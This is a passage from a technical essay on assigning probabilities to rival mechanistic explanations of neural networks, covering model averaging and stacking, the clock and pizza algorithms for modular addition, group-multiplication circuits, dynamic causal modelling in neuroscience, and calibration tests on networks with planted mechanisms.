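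This has the form of a posterior, but it describes an idealised learner that weighs the strategies during training. A weight of 0.5 means training has left the transformer halfway between them, and an analyst could be completely sure of that. Testing the finished transformer on more sequences wouldn't move the weight towards 0 or 1, but training it for longer might. The weight is therefore only a proxy for the probability of an explanation of the finished network. The prior also isn't fixed in advance, because the researchers chose β to match the outputs they were explaining.

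The weights on the algorithms are based on behaviour alone. Wurgaft and colleagues emphasise that their model predicts the transformer's outputs without access to its weights, and they use no ablations. An output of 0.85 could come from two circuits whose contributions add up, or from one circuit that computes an intermediate answer. The same limitation applies to any account that only describes outputs as an interpolation between algorithms. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had already applied the idea of interpolation to a related task.

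Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, supply some of the missing evidence. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, according to one of K sets of probabilities. They then mean-ablated the connections between components one at a time and found that, for this task at least, the main generalising and memorising strategies have different mechanisms. The generalising strategy used an induction circuit. The memorising strategy used a circuit that summarises the sequence to identify its source, then uses the summary to retrieve the stored probabilities.

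Gibson and colleagues also give a different explanation for why a transformer trained on more varied data generalises first. They attribute it to a race between circuits, won by whichever forms sooner. A race could produce behaviour that the Bayesian formula fits well, so the good fit doesn't show that training weighs loss against complexity in this way. An analyst could test the averaging claim by ablating the generalising circuit in a transformer near the crossover. If the transformer adds the outputs of two circuits, its predictions should move towards those of the memorising predictor.

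### Stacking and Bayesian model combination

Statisticians have other ways to choose weights when no single model generated the data. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls model averaging "soft model selection" because it spreads weight across models only until there is enough data to tell them apart. In his example, a point belongs to a class if it is inside at least two of three overlapping circles. An equal vote among the circles is always right, but model averaging becomes less accurate as data accumulate because it shifts all its weight to one circle.

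Stacking instead chooses the weights that predict best. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, choose weights w that add up to 1 and maximise

Σ log[Σ w_e p(y_i|e)]

The outer sum runs over the results and the inner one over the candidates. Each candidate must be fitted without result i before it predicts that result. This matters for algorithm hypotheses too, because distributed alignment search fits a variable's location to make the swaps succeed. The weights need not concentrate on one candidate as data accumulate, but they aren't probabilities that the candidates are true.

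Bayesian model combination calculates a posterior over mixtures of models, where each candidate mixture has its own set of weights. Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, tried this with ten decision trees and 59,049 sets of weights. Across 50 data sets, the combinations had an average accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 81.6% for ordinary Bayesian model averaging and 82.4% for a single tree. Ordinary averaging did worse partly because it turns small differences in accuracy into very unequal weights.

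To compare the methods, suppose the analyst runs 100 swaps on the switching network that adds three numbers, and 60 match algorithm A while 40 match algorithm B. Each algorithm assigns 95% probability to its own answer and 5% to the other's. The last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the results.

| Method | Weight on A | Typical probability given to the result |
|---|---|---|
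| Model averaging | over 0.999 | 0.29 |
| Stacking | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Bayesian model combination, uniform prior | 0.61, with a 95% interval from about 0.50 to 0.71 | 0.51 |
| The correct switching rule | 1 or 0, depending on the input | 0.95 |

Bayesian model combination gives a true posterior over the proportions of the mixture. With 1,000 swaps in the same ratio, its interval would shrink to about 0.58 to 0.65, whereas ordinary averaging would only raise the probability of A. Neither stacking nor combination does much better than a coin toss, because a fixed weight doesn't identify which inputs use which algorithm.

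*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (Yao, Pirš and colleagues, 2021) lets the weights depend on the input. If the analyst groups the inputs by their first number, each group gets its own weights, and a prior pulls these towards the average for all groups. The data determine the strength of this pull, so a group with only a few swaps borrows information from the others. The method produces a posterior over the weights.

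Ordinary averaging is appropriate if the network uses the same algorithm on every input. An analyst can check this by seeing whether one candidate does best on every kind of input. Hierarchical stacking is better if the network switches between algorithms and the analyst knows which input features might affect the switch but not the exact rule. Once the analyst finds a plausible rule, they should add it to the candidates.

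Bayesian model combination suits a network that blends algorithms in fixed proportions. An estimated proportion of 0.61 isn't enough to show that a network blends them, since the switching network gives the same estimate. The analyst has to look at individual runs to see whether the network divides its probability between the two answers.

Stacking is most useful when the analyst only needs predictions for inputs and interventions like those already tested. If most of the next inputs have large first numbers, so that the network uses A for only 10% of them, the old weights would still give A's answer a probability of about 60% on every swap.

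## When the right algorithm is not on the list: modular arithmetic and group multiplication

Hierarchical stacking lets the weights on the algorithms vary with the input, but researchers still have to propose the algorithms. In small networks trained on arithmetic, they have more than once found good evidence for one account when a better account was not among the candidates. Nobody in these disputes computed a posterior over the accounts, approximated one, or used a stand-in, so the probabilities below only illustrate what a posterior would have given.

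### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as when a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. Many of the networks arranged the numbers around circles, with the number a at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

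The whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are, and one network usually has several circles with different values of k.

The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, which gives a new point on the circle. To do this, the network has to multiply the inputs' coordinates, which the attention mechanism can do.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to determine which line, or pizza slice, contains the midpoint. This requires absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs, the units that turn negative numbers into zero. The algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Using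 several circles mostly solves this. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

The two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock and pizza scores are both highest for the right answer, but the pizza score also depends on the distance between the inputs. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence with distance irrelevance, which is the typical spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. A second measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in each input. It is close to 1 for the pizza and lower for the clock. A standard transformer had a distance irrelevance of 0.85 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.33. A transformer with its attention fixed at a constant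 had 0.17 and 0.99.

In the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from each main circle, and the clock formula explained 75%. Suppose an analyst lists only these two algorithms, with equal priors and a Gaussian error of half a standard deviation. Even if the 205,379 scores provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, the posterior odds favor the pizza algorithm by about 13,000 to one.

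### Is a tally of trained networks a good prior?

Zhong and colleagues also trained many transformers between these two extremes, mixing constant and normal attention according to an attention rate that ranged from 0 (constant) to 1 (normal). Among networks with circles, the clock algorithm dominated above a threshold rate and the pizza algorithm dominated below it. This threshold was higher in wider networks.

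If the next network differs from the counted ones only in its random seed, the share of clocks among them is a sound prior probability for the clock. Otherwise the analyst has to choose which networks to count (the reference class). The experiment drew attention rates evenly between 0 and 1, but an ordinary transformer has a rate of 1. If networks switched to the clock at a rate of 0.6, counting all of them would give the clock a prior of 40%, even though nearly every network with normal attention would be a clock.

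Counting only exact matches avoids this but may leave very few networks. Logistic regression is a reasonable compromise. Zhong and colleagues used it to draw the boundary between the algorithms, and it can also give a probability for any combination of width and attention rate. It can't correct for features that nobody varied, such as a different training set.

A tally may also leave out the networks that nobody understands. The main plots of clocks and pizzas cover only networks with circles, and these were a minority:

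| Layers in the transformer | Share with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 6% |

Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. The cut-off for a circle was strict, and some networks that missed it still resembled the pizza algorithm on both measurements, so these shares probably understate how often the two algorithms occur. But *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, and cites Zhong and colleagues among them. An analyst would be almost certain of a circle after counting studies, but would give it a probability of about a third after counting these one-layer networks.

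### The clock comes into doubt

The labels in a tally can be wrong too. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not occur naturally in practice. They studied all the first-layer neurons that share a value of k as one group. Before the ReLU, each of these neurons is roughly the sum of one wave for each input:

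cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

They prove that if φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the group of neurons encodes the pizza's midpoint. If the two vary independently, it encodes both inputs separately, in the shape of a torus (the surface of a ring), which nobody had listed before. Neither case produces the clock's circle.

They then examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two directions captured over 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the pizza's disc. In a multilayer perceptron that received the two inputs side by side, the points formed the torus. By this analysis, the tally should probably count no networks as clocks.

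That conclusion may be too strong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that a few neurons in the normal-attention networks contain a wave in a + b, which is what a clock would compute. The normal and constant-attention networks still differ detectably on every measure, most of all on gradient symmetricity. The normal networks may be mainly pizzas with a small clock component. If so, a list with only a pure clock and a pure pizza omits the right candidate.

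*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) treats the clock and pizza algorithms as versions of one abstract algorithm. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors this way, but the neurons with one value of k can still narrow the answer down to numbers that are close together on their circle, and several values of k together leave one answer. The theory predicts that the number of values needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in clocks, pizzas and multilayer perceptrons.

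If they are right, "clock", "pizza" and "approximate remainder theorem" don't belong on one list, because the third includes the other two.

### Matrices or cosets?

The dispute over group multiplication was sharper, because two teams studied the same architecture on the same task and reached different conclusions. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. The main example is the 120 permutations of five objects, where combining two permutations means doing one after the other. The network receives two permutations, a and b, and must output their combination, ab. It has one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

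Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, based their account on representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. They proposed that the network does the following:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c, and add up the diagonal of the result. This total is highest when c = ab.

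The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

They had several kinds of evidence. In the network they studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores and almost all of the variance in the input weights. They could recover the product matrices from the hidden neurons. When they ablated the part of the neurons' activity that encodes the larger of these matrices, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Ablating the parts that encode only ρ(a) or ρ(b) made no difference.

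Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple circuit that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. They explain the network's computation using cosets. The 24 permutations that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, meaning that combining any two of them gives another of the 24. Combining each member of the subgroup with the same permutation from outside it gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 5.

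In this account, a neuron adds one number for the left permutation and one for the right, and the two numbers cancel exactly when the permutations' product belongs to the neuron's coset. If the neuron fires, the product is not in that coset. There are 25 cosets of the form "object i moves to place j", and together they identify every permutation.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks. Over 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall. Removing the remaining neurons left the accuracy unchanged in 126 networks and lowered it to 98% or 99% in the other two. They then correctly predicted the results of several interventions. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution ruined the network, but reversing both did no harm, since the two numbers still cancel. Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value helped, because the neuron then fires for every result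 outside its coset.

They also reinterpreted the earlier evidence, arguing that the output scores match the representation account because the number of cosets two permutations share is correlated with the diagonal sum in step 3. They added that the representation account predicts neither the concentration on cosets nor the benefit of absolute values.

Suppose an analyst lists the two accounts with equal priors and treats those last two findings as independent. If the representation account predicts the opposite of both findings, the usual 5% error rate gives the coset account a posterior probability of 99.7%. If the representation account makes no prediction, and so assigns each finding a probability of 50%, the coset account's posterior is 78%. The coset account has the higher posterior in both cases, but both accounts were incomplete.

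### The account that was missing

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that both teams had overlooked. The most important representation of the five-object permutations acts on four-dimensional space. That space contains five evenly spaced points, which the representation's matrices shuffle just as the permutations shuffle the objects. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points, and its inputs depend on where the two permutations send them, measured along a direction that all the neurons share.

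When the network adds up the neurons for all 25 pairs, a candidate's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer. Wu and colleagues prove that, for this representation, the right answer scores highest.

Both earlier teams had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer. Their two observations are compatible, because a neuron's input weights have the new structure exactly when they are constant on cosets and come from a single representation.

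The new account also explains why the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained from 50 random seeds learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another. The smallest set of points that the common representation permutes has 5 members, which takes 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs 10 points and 100 neurons. A simplicity prior based on matrix size would have given the two equal probability.

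### Reserving probability for "none of these"

The simplest precaution is to add a "none of these" hypothesis, like the catch-all in the example of the two attention heads. That catch-all gained probability because every listed hypothesis failed the last experiment. Here the coset account passed its intervention tests, which lowers the probability of "none of these".

The coset account's predictions include the effects of swapping the two inputs' weights, reversing the left sign, reversing the right sign, reversing both, and using absolute values, as well as which of two kinds of noise should do more harm. If the coset account and "none of these" start at 50% each, and "none of these" again gives every result a probability of 50%, then six independent successes reduce the probability of "none of these" to 2%.

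Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no useful subgroups, so the networks can't be using cosets. All six results went in the same direction as before. An unlisted algorithm can easily produce these results, so their probability under "none of these" should have been much closer to 95% than to 50%. At 95%, the posterior probability of "none of these" would have stayed at 50% throughout. Finding this out required training a set of control networks, and the analyst would need suitable controls for every new kind of experiment.

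The prior for "none of these" could come from the share of networks that no known account fits. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and found that 45 departed from their account. That suggests a prior of about 45% for the next network trained the same way, even if the list includes the newest account. The drawback is that nearly half of the averaged forecast would be a guess.

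### Checking each account on its own

An analyst can also check how well each account fits on its own. This takes little work, but someone has to decide what counts as a good fit. The clock formula explained 75% of the variance in a network that was much closer to the pizza algorithm. The representation account left 15% of the variance in the output scores unexplained, and removing that part didn't change the loss, so it looked like harmless noise.

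How much of the network an account covers also matters. The representation account described what the ReLUs compute but not how. The coset account didn't mention the bias, a constant added to each output score, although Wu and colleagues found that it was large. Many input weights would also satisfy the coset description, and some of them would make the network perform badly. None of these gaps lowers a score based only on the predictions an account makes.

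### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Compact proofs are a stricter test. Wu and colleagues wrote programs that take a network's weights and an explanation, and return an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. A program of this kind

1. builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly,
2. calculates the margin by which the idealised network's right answer beats every wrong one,
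3. calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, and
4. counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit.

A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks everything against the real weights. Running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee without requiring any understanding, so a good explanation should also save time. Under the new explanation, the idealised network treats all inputs alike, so one run is enough to find its margin.

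| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy, 100 networks | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| New account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |

The 50.4% figure averages two very different groups of networks. The guarantee was zero for the 45 networks that didn't fit the account and averaged 91.7% for the other 55. In some of the 45, the neurons didn't share a single direction, and in others some pairs of points were missing.

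A low guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation. In the XOR network, for example, the circuit made of units 1 and 2 has idealised totals of 1, 2, 2 and 1, while the real totals are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The idealised totals are only 0.5 from the threshold of 1.5, so the method can certify the two inputs for which the totals agree, but not the two for which they differ by 2. The guarantee is therefore 50%, although the circuit gets every answer right by itself. The method penalises the circuit for leaving out units that contribute, even when their contribution helps. The bound may also be loose because of how the program was written, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions for the coset account may have been too pessimistic.

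The main difficulty is that a researcher has to write a separate program for each explanation. The explanation must also be detailed enough to rebuild the network's weights, and the published circuits for GPT-2 small, which list components and connections, are much less detailed than that. Even a tight guarantee covers only the accuracy and doesn't give a probability that the explanation is right.

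## Twenty years of the same method on brain networks

Neuroscientists have calculated probabilities for rival mechanisms since the early 2000s, with much less access to the system than researchers have to an artificial network. Their main method, dynamic causal modelling (DCM), uses brain recordings to infer which regions influence which others. Friston, Harrison and Penny introduced it in *Dynamic causal modelling* (2003). *Ten simple rules for dynamic causal modeling* (Stephan, Penny and colleagues, 2010) reports that PubMed listed more than 100 papers on DCM by September 2009. A DCM analysis has an explicit prior, likelihood and list of candidate mechanisms, so its results approximate true posteriors.

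### From a wiring diagram to a predicted scan

Each candidate is a wiring diagram of a few brain regions. It specifies which regions the stimulus reaches directly, which regions influence each other, and which of these influences change with the experimental condition. The analyst turns each diagram into a generative model, a set of equations that predicts the recorded signal. For functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, the model has two stages. The first describes neural activity:

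dx/dt = (A + Σ u_j B_j)x + Cu

Here x is the activity of each region, and u lists the experimental inputs, such as whether a sound is playing. A contains the strengths of the connections between regions, B_j contains the changes that input j makes to those strengths, and C contains the direct effects of the inputs. The diagram determines which entries must be zero.

The second stage converts activity into a predicted scan. Activity in a region dilates its blood vessels, so more blood flows in, which changes the blood's volume and oxygen content. The predicted signal depends on both, and the model adds Gaussian noise to it.

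A diagram doesn't fix the strengths of its connections. The analyst gives these a prior and averages over it to get the model evidence, which is the probability of the data under the diagram as a whole:

p(y|m) = ∫ p(y|θ, m) p(θ|m) dθ

Here y is the data, m is the diagram, and θ stands for the connection strengths and other unknowns. The evidence serves as the likelihood when the analyst compares diagrams. The integral is usually too hard to calculate, so DCM approximates its logarithm by maximising

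F = 𝔼_q[log p(y|θ, m)] − KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ|m)]

where q is an approximate posterior over θ. The first term measures fit and the second measures complexity. Apart from the sign, this is the objective used for learned masks, but q now describes the unknowns within one diagram, and the analyst repeats the calculation for every diagram. An extra connection adds to the complexity only if the data move its strength away from the prior. Researchers usually treat a difference of 3 in log evidence as strong, since it corresponds to odds of about 20 to one.

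### How speech enters the network

Penny, Stephan and colleagues applied this in *Comparing Families of Dynamic Causal Models* (2010) to brain scans of people who heard speech, sometimes played backwards to make it unintelligible. The researchers modelled three regions on the left side of the brain: P and A, at the back and front of a groove in the temporal lobe, and F, in the frontal lobe. The sound could enter through one or more of these regions, which gives 7 possibilities. Intelligible speech could alter any combination of the six connections between them, or none, which gives 64. They fitted all 448 resulting diagrams to each person's data.

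There are two ways to combine the results across people. A fixed-effects comparison assumes that everyone has the same diagram and multiplies each diagram's evidence across people. A random-effects comparison, which Klaas Stephan and four co-authors introduced in 2009, allows the diagram to differ between people and estimates how common each one is in the population. The version used here repeatedly assigns each person a diagram, with probability proportional to the diagram's current share times its evidence for that person, then draws new shares based on the assignments.

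| Where the sound enters | Fixed-effects posterior | Expected share of people | Probability of being the most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| P only | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| A only | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| F only | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| each of the four combinations | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The fixed-effects odds for P over A are about 100 billion to one because that comparison assumes the same model holds for everyone. The random-effects results are much less certain. The 0.03 for each combination appears to be what remains of the prior. If we subtract it from every row and rescale, about half the people's scans favour P, three in ten favour A and one in six favour F.

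The last column gives the exceedance probability, which is the chance that a model is the most common one in the group. Entry through P has a 78% chance of being the most common, but the chance that the sound enters through P in a particular person is closer to the expected share of 0.44. *Dynamic causal modelling of effective connectivity from fMRI* (2010) found a similar gap among healthy volunteers in a study of Parkinson's disease. The leading model had a 57% chance of having generated any one person's data and a 90% chance of being the most common model. Later software corrects the exceedance probability for the possibility that the differences between the shares arose by chance.

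### Comparing families and averaging inside them

Each row of the table is a family, a group of diagrams that share a feature. Penny and colleagues compare families because the best individual diagram can depend on which others are on the list. In their example, diagram 1 is best for 7 of 17 people and diagram 2 is best for the other 10. Adding diagram 3, which closely resembles diagram 2, makes it the best for 4 of those 10, so diagram 1 now leads diagram 2 by 7 to 6. A family containing diagrams 2 and 3 would still have all 10.

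Each family gets the same prior probability, however many members it has, as with groups of equivalent circuits. Unlike those circuits, the diagrams in a family only have to agree on the feature in question, so an analyst can sort the same 448 diagrams one way to ask where sound enters and another way to ask which connections change.

The second sorting was less conclusive. Among the 64 diagrams in which sound enters only through P, the fixed-effects posterior was 0.64 for diagrams in which intelligible speech mainly changes forward connections (from P towards F), 0.29 for an even balance and 0.07 for mainly backward connections.

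Penny and colleagues then used model averaging to estimate the connection strengths in family P, counting a missing connection as zero. Sixteen of the 64 diagrams were probable enough to include. None was clearly best, but their average was easier to interpret. In it, intelligible speech strengthened the connections from P to A and from P to F but did not clearly change the other four.

An earlier analysis of these scans had selected a diagram with exactly those two changes. It used simpler approximations to the evidence, which apply a fixed penalty for each connection. Its ten best diagrams averaged 2.4 changing connections, while the ten best under F averaged 4.5. An analyst who reported only the best diagram would therefore have reported a different network depending on the approximation.

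### Can a badly fitting model win?

In *Response to commentaries on our paper* (2013), Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues defended a critique of DCM that they had published the year before. They had argued that the number of possible models explodes, that the selection procedure may not be valid, and that the models are hard to validate.

The number of possible models grows fast. The Parkinson's study put it at about 10 billion for four regions, and compared 48 of them. Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012), in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models*, studied a shortcut that fits only the largest model and uses that fit to estimate the evidence for every smaller one. Faster computing also helps. *Characterizing Network Search Algorithms Developed for Dynamic Causal Modeling* (2021) fitted all 65,536 models in a restricted set to each of ten cases.

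Neither approach can reveal that the analyst has left out an important region. In DCM for fMRI, the data are the signals from the chosen regions, so adding a region changes the data. Stephan and colleagues warn that analysts can't use the model evidence to compare models fitted to different data.

The argument about validity continued in *A discussion of causal inference on fMRI data*, an online debate that the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack published in 2013. Tal Yarkoni, a participant, said the critique had shown that DCM couldn't reliably distinguish plausible families of models from wildly implausible ones. He asked why anyone should then trust it to choose between two plausible models, which is presumably harder.

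Friston, Daunizeau and Stephan replied to the critique in *Model selection and gobbledygook* (2013). According to Micah Allen, a DCM user in the debate, they answered that the comparison had given every model the same prior, and that a researcher who considers a model absurd should give it a lower one. In his summary, they also argued that listing more models spreads the probability more thinly, which makes the best one harder to find.

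This is correct Bayesian logic, but it only partly answers Yarkoni. A low prior removes only the models that the researcher already knows to be absurd. The data have to rule out any other absurd models, and the simulations raised doubts about whether they can.

The dispute about fit is easier to resolve. Friston and colleagues point out that a model that fits poorly can still be the best one. If the recording is pure noise, the best model predicts no signal, and a model that fits the fluctuations is worse. Stephan and colleagues had already argued that poor fit alone can't produce a false inference. Poldrack took this to mean that a model could explain 0.1% of the variance and still be acceptable if it did better than the alternative, which he called "mathematically correct but scientifically wrongheaded". His own group had given up on DCM because the models generally fitted the data very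 badly.

Both sides have a point, because the posterior only compares the listed models with each other. Allen reported that his models explained about 6–12% of the variance, while he would expect 20–60% from a design that suits the method. A posterior of 0.99 for a model that explains 6% could be a sound comparison, but it doesn't show whether the other 94% is noise or brain activity the model missed. Researchers can estimate how much is noise by repeating a stimulus, and they should report that estimate alongside the posterior.

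### Consistent answers and correct ones

Some DCM results are consistent across people. In *Dynamic causal modelling of evoked potentials* (2007), Garrido, Kilner and colleagues studied why the brain responds differently to a rare sound in a series of common ones. They compared models in which the difference came from changes in forward connections, backward connections or both. The forward model beat the backward one in all but one person. This consistency is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from a mistaken assumption shared by all the fits.

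Such a mistake could occur in modeling blood flow. Daniel Handwerker, another participant in the debate, had run a small analysis in which a modest, realistic change in the dip that follows a blood-oxygen response reversed the estimated direction of influence between regions. Allen replied that users can substitute another blood-flow model and compare the evidence. This requires a good alternative, and Handwerker doubted that any existing model could handle how much the response varies across the brain.

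Animal experiments provide a better check because researchers can record from the neurons directly. In rats with epileptic seizures, researchers used DCM to infer from fMRI data where the seizures began, and electrode recordings confirmed the location. Stephan and colleagues consider this good evidence for the method. A developer of a rival method disputed this in a comment on Poldrack's page. The developer said that DCM had underperformed in that study even with only three regions, and that the rival method performed perfectly once it included DCM's correction for blood flow.

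Simulations provide another check, because the researcher knows which model generated the data. *There's no such thing as a 'true' model* finds that the comparison can choose a model with more changing connections than the one that generated the data, and attributes this to the form of the complexity penalty. The fitting procedure can also stop at a low peak of F, so a diagram can lose even if it is right. *Empirical Bayes for Group (DCM) Studies* (2015) warns that F may have several peaks in the more complex models used for electrical recordings, and *Topographic Variation in Human Neurotransmitter Receptor Densities Explains Differences in Intracranial EEG* (2025) still lists this as a limitation.

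An intervention can expose a missing candidate model more directly. *Causal evidence for lateral prefrontal cortex dynamics supporting cognitive control* (2017) used magnetic stimulation to disrupt parts of the frontal cortex. Stimulating one area had an effect the researchers hadn't anticipated, so they added families of models with connections that the original model lacked. Families with one of these connections then had an exceedance probability of 0.9992.

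### Do neurons step or ramp during a decision?

The same problems arise when researchers compare explanations of a single neuron. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and moves its eyes to show their overall direction. Meanwhile, the average firing rate of many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually rises or falls. Neuroscientists commonly took this as a sign that the neurons accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold, a process called drift-diffusion.

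An average over many trials can hide what happens on each one. Suppose a neuron's firing rate jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second at a random moment within a half-second window. Halfway through the window, the rate has jumped on half the trials, so the average is 30. Over the whole window, the average rises smoothly, even though the rate on each trial changes in a single jump.

In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) fitted a stepping model and a ramping model to the spikes from individual trials. The stepping model usually described the neurons better. This kind of comparison scores the two models for each neuron. The number of neurons that the stepping model fits better is at most a stand-in for the posterior probability that the brain area makes decisions in steps.

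Critics objected that the ramping model's mathematical description of drift-diffusion was flawed and had biased the comparison. Chandrasekaran, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2018), in *Brittleness in model selection analysis of single neuron firing rates*, found a more general problem. They simulated data from one theory and added small complications, such as a slightly different distribution of spikes or a second signal mixed in with the first. The comparison could then rank a model of the other theory higher.

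For example, suppose a neuron ramps in the same way on every trial and fires 15 spikes on average in a window halfway through. A stepping neuron with the same average might fire about 10 spikes if it hasn't jumped yet and 20 if it has. Researchers often assume Poisson noise, whose variance equals its mean. Under that assumption, the ramping model predicts a variance of 15 across trials, and the stepping model predicts 40. If the real neuron ramps but has a variance of 30, the data from 100 trials would typically favour the stepping model by thousands to one, because the noise assumption is wrong.

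Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) extended both models. Their more flexible ramping model accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model, and the results held in additional datasets. For many neurons, the ramps had large random fluctuations. A ramp that fluctuates enough can rise almost as suddenly as a step, so the two categories had become less distinct.

Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) then recorded from many LIP neurons at once in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, which let them study a single decision without averaging over trials. A commentary by Talluri and Nienborg (2024), *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, describes the result as further evidence for drift-diffusion. It compares recording many neurons at once to watching a whole flock of birds turn, since watching one bird wouldn't show how the flock does it.

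The original list may also have been too short. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) uses a model in which a shared signal accumulates evidence until it reaches a bound, and all the recorded neurons then switch to a different way of encoding that signal. A neuron's activity can therefore change gradually and then jump. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026), monkeys made one eye movement to show that they had finished deciding and another to show what they had decided, while researchers recorded from 3,566 LIP neurons over 31 sessions. Finishing the decision and choosing an option may be two processes that need separate explanations, rather than a single "decision" that steps or ramps.

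### Lessons for artificial networks

Random-effects comparison would transfer well, with separately trained networks in place of people. Suppose an analyst has 20 networks that do modular addition. The evidence favours the clock algorithm in twelve of them and the pizza algorithm in eight, each by 20 to one. A fixed-effects comparison gives odds of 160,000 to one that all 20 use the clock algorithm. A random-effects comparison with a uniform prior gives the clock algorithm an expected share of about 0.60, a much more sensible prior for the next network trained the same way. It also counts an ambiguous network as partly one and partly the other, so the analyst needs no cut-off for labelling it.

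Family comparison is useful when many circuits share an important feature. An analyst could ask whether a behaviour depends on a particular attention head without first choosing the best of several hundred circuits. The choice between fixed and random effects also applies to a single network that uses different algorithms for different inputs, with the inputs in place of the people.

The work on LIP neurons also suggests testing the model comparison before trusting its posterior. The analyst can simulate intervention results from each candidate explanation, change the assumed errors slightly, and check whether the candidate that generated the results still has the highest posterior probability. The error allowed for a simplified explanation can determine which candidate is favored, as the Poisson assumption did for LIP neurons.

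Other difficulties largely disappear in artificial networks. Researchers can read the activations exactly, so they don't need a model of blood flow. If they think a circuit omits an important component, they can add it and compare the two versions on the same outputs, which DCM for fMRI can't do. They can also ablate a disputed connection in a language model on thousands of prompts, whereas the stimulation study needed human volunteers and a magnetic coil to disrupt a patch of cortex.

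With this access, measurement noise no longer explains a poor fit. A brain model that explains 10% of the variance may be adequate if most of the rest is scanner noise. When an explanation of an artificial network accounts for 10% of the variation in its output, it has left out or wrongly described the computation that produces the other 90%.

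## Testing calibration on networks with planted mechanisms

Suppose an analyst assigns a 90% probability to the claim that a particular network uses the clock algorithm. The network has only one set of weights, so the claim is either right or wrong, and neither outcome would show whether 90% was a sensible figure. Calibration is a property of many claims, so the analyst has to decide which claims to count.

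### Scoring networks, components or interventions

The most direct way to test calibration is to compute a posterior for each of 200 networks with planted mechanisms and check how often the most probable algorithm is the planted one. This matches how most readers would interpret the probability, but each network supplies only one result.

The analyst can also test calibration on statements about components, such as "this connection belongs to the circuit". A network with 1,000 connections gives 1,000 such statements, but they tend to be right or wrong together, because one badly chosen circuit makes many of them false. Error bars should therefore reflect the variation between networks.

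A third way to test calibration is to hold back some interventions, predict their results by model averaging, and then run them. This needs no planted mechanism, so it works on any language model. But good predictions don't guarantee the right mechanism. In the shape network, the "verdict" and "two shapes" accounts would be equally well calibrated on swaps of the whole group of neurons.

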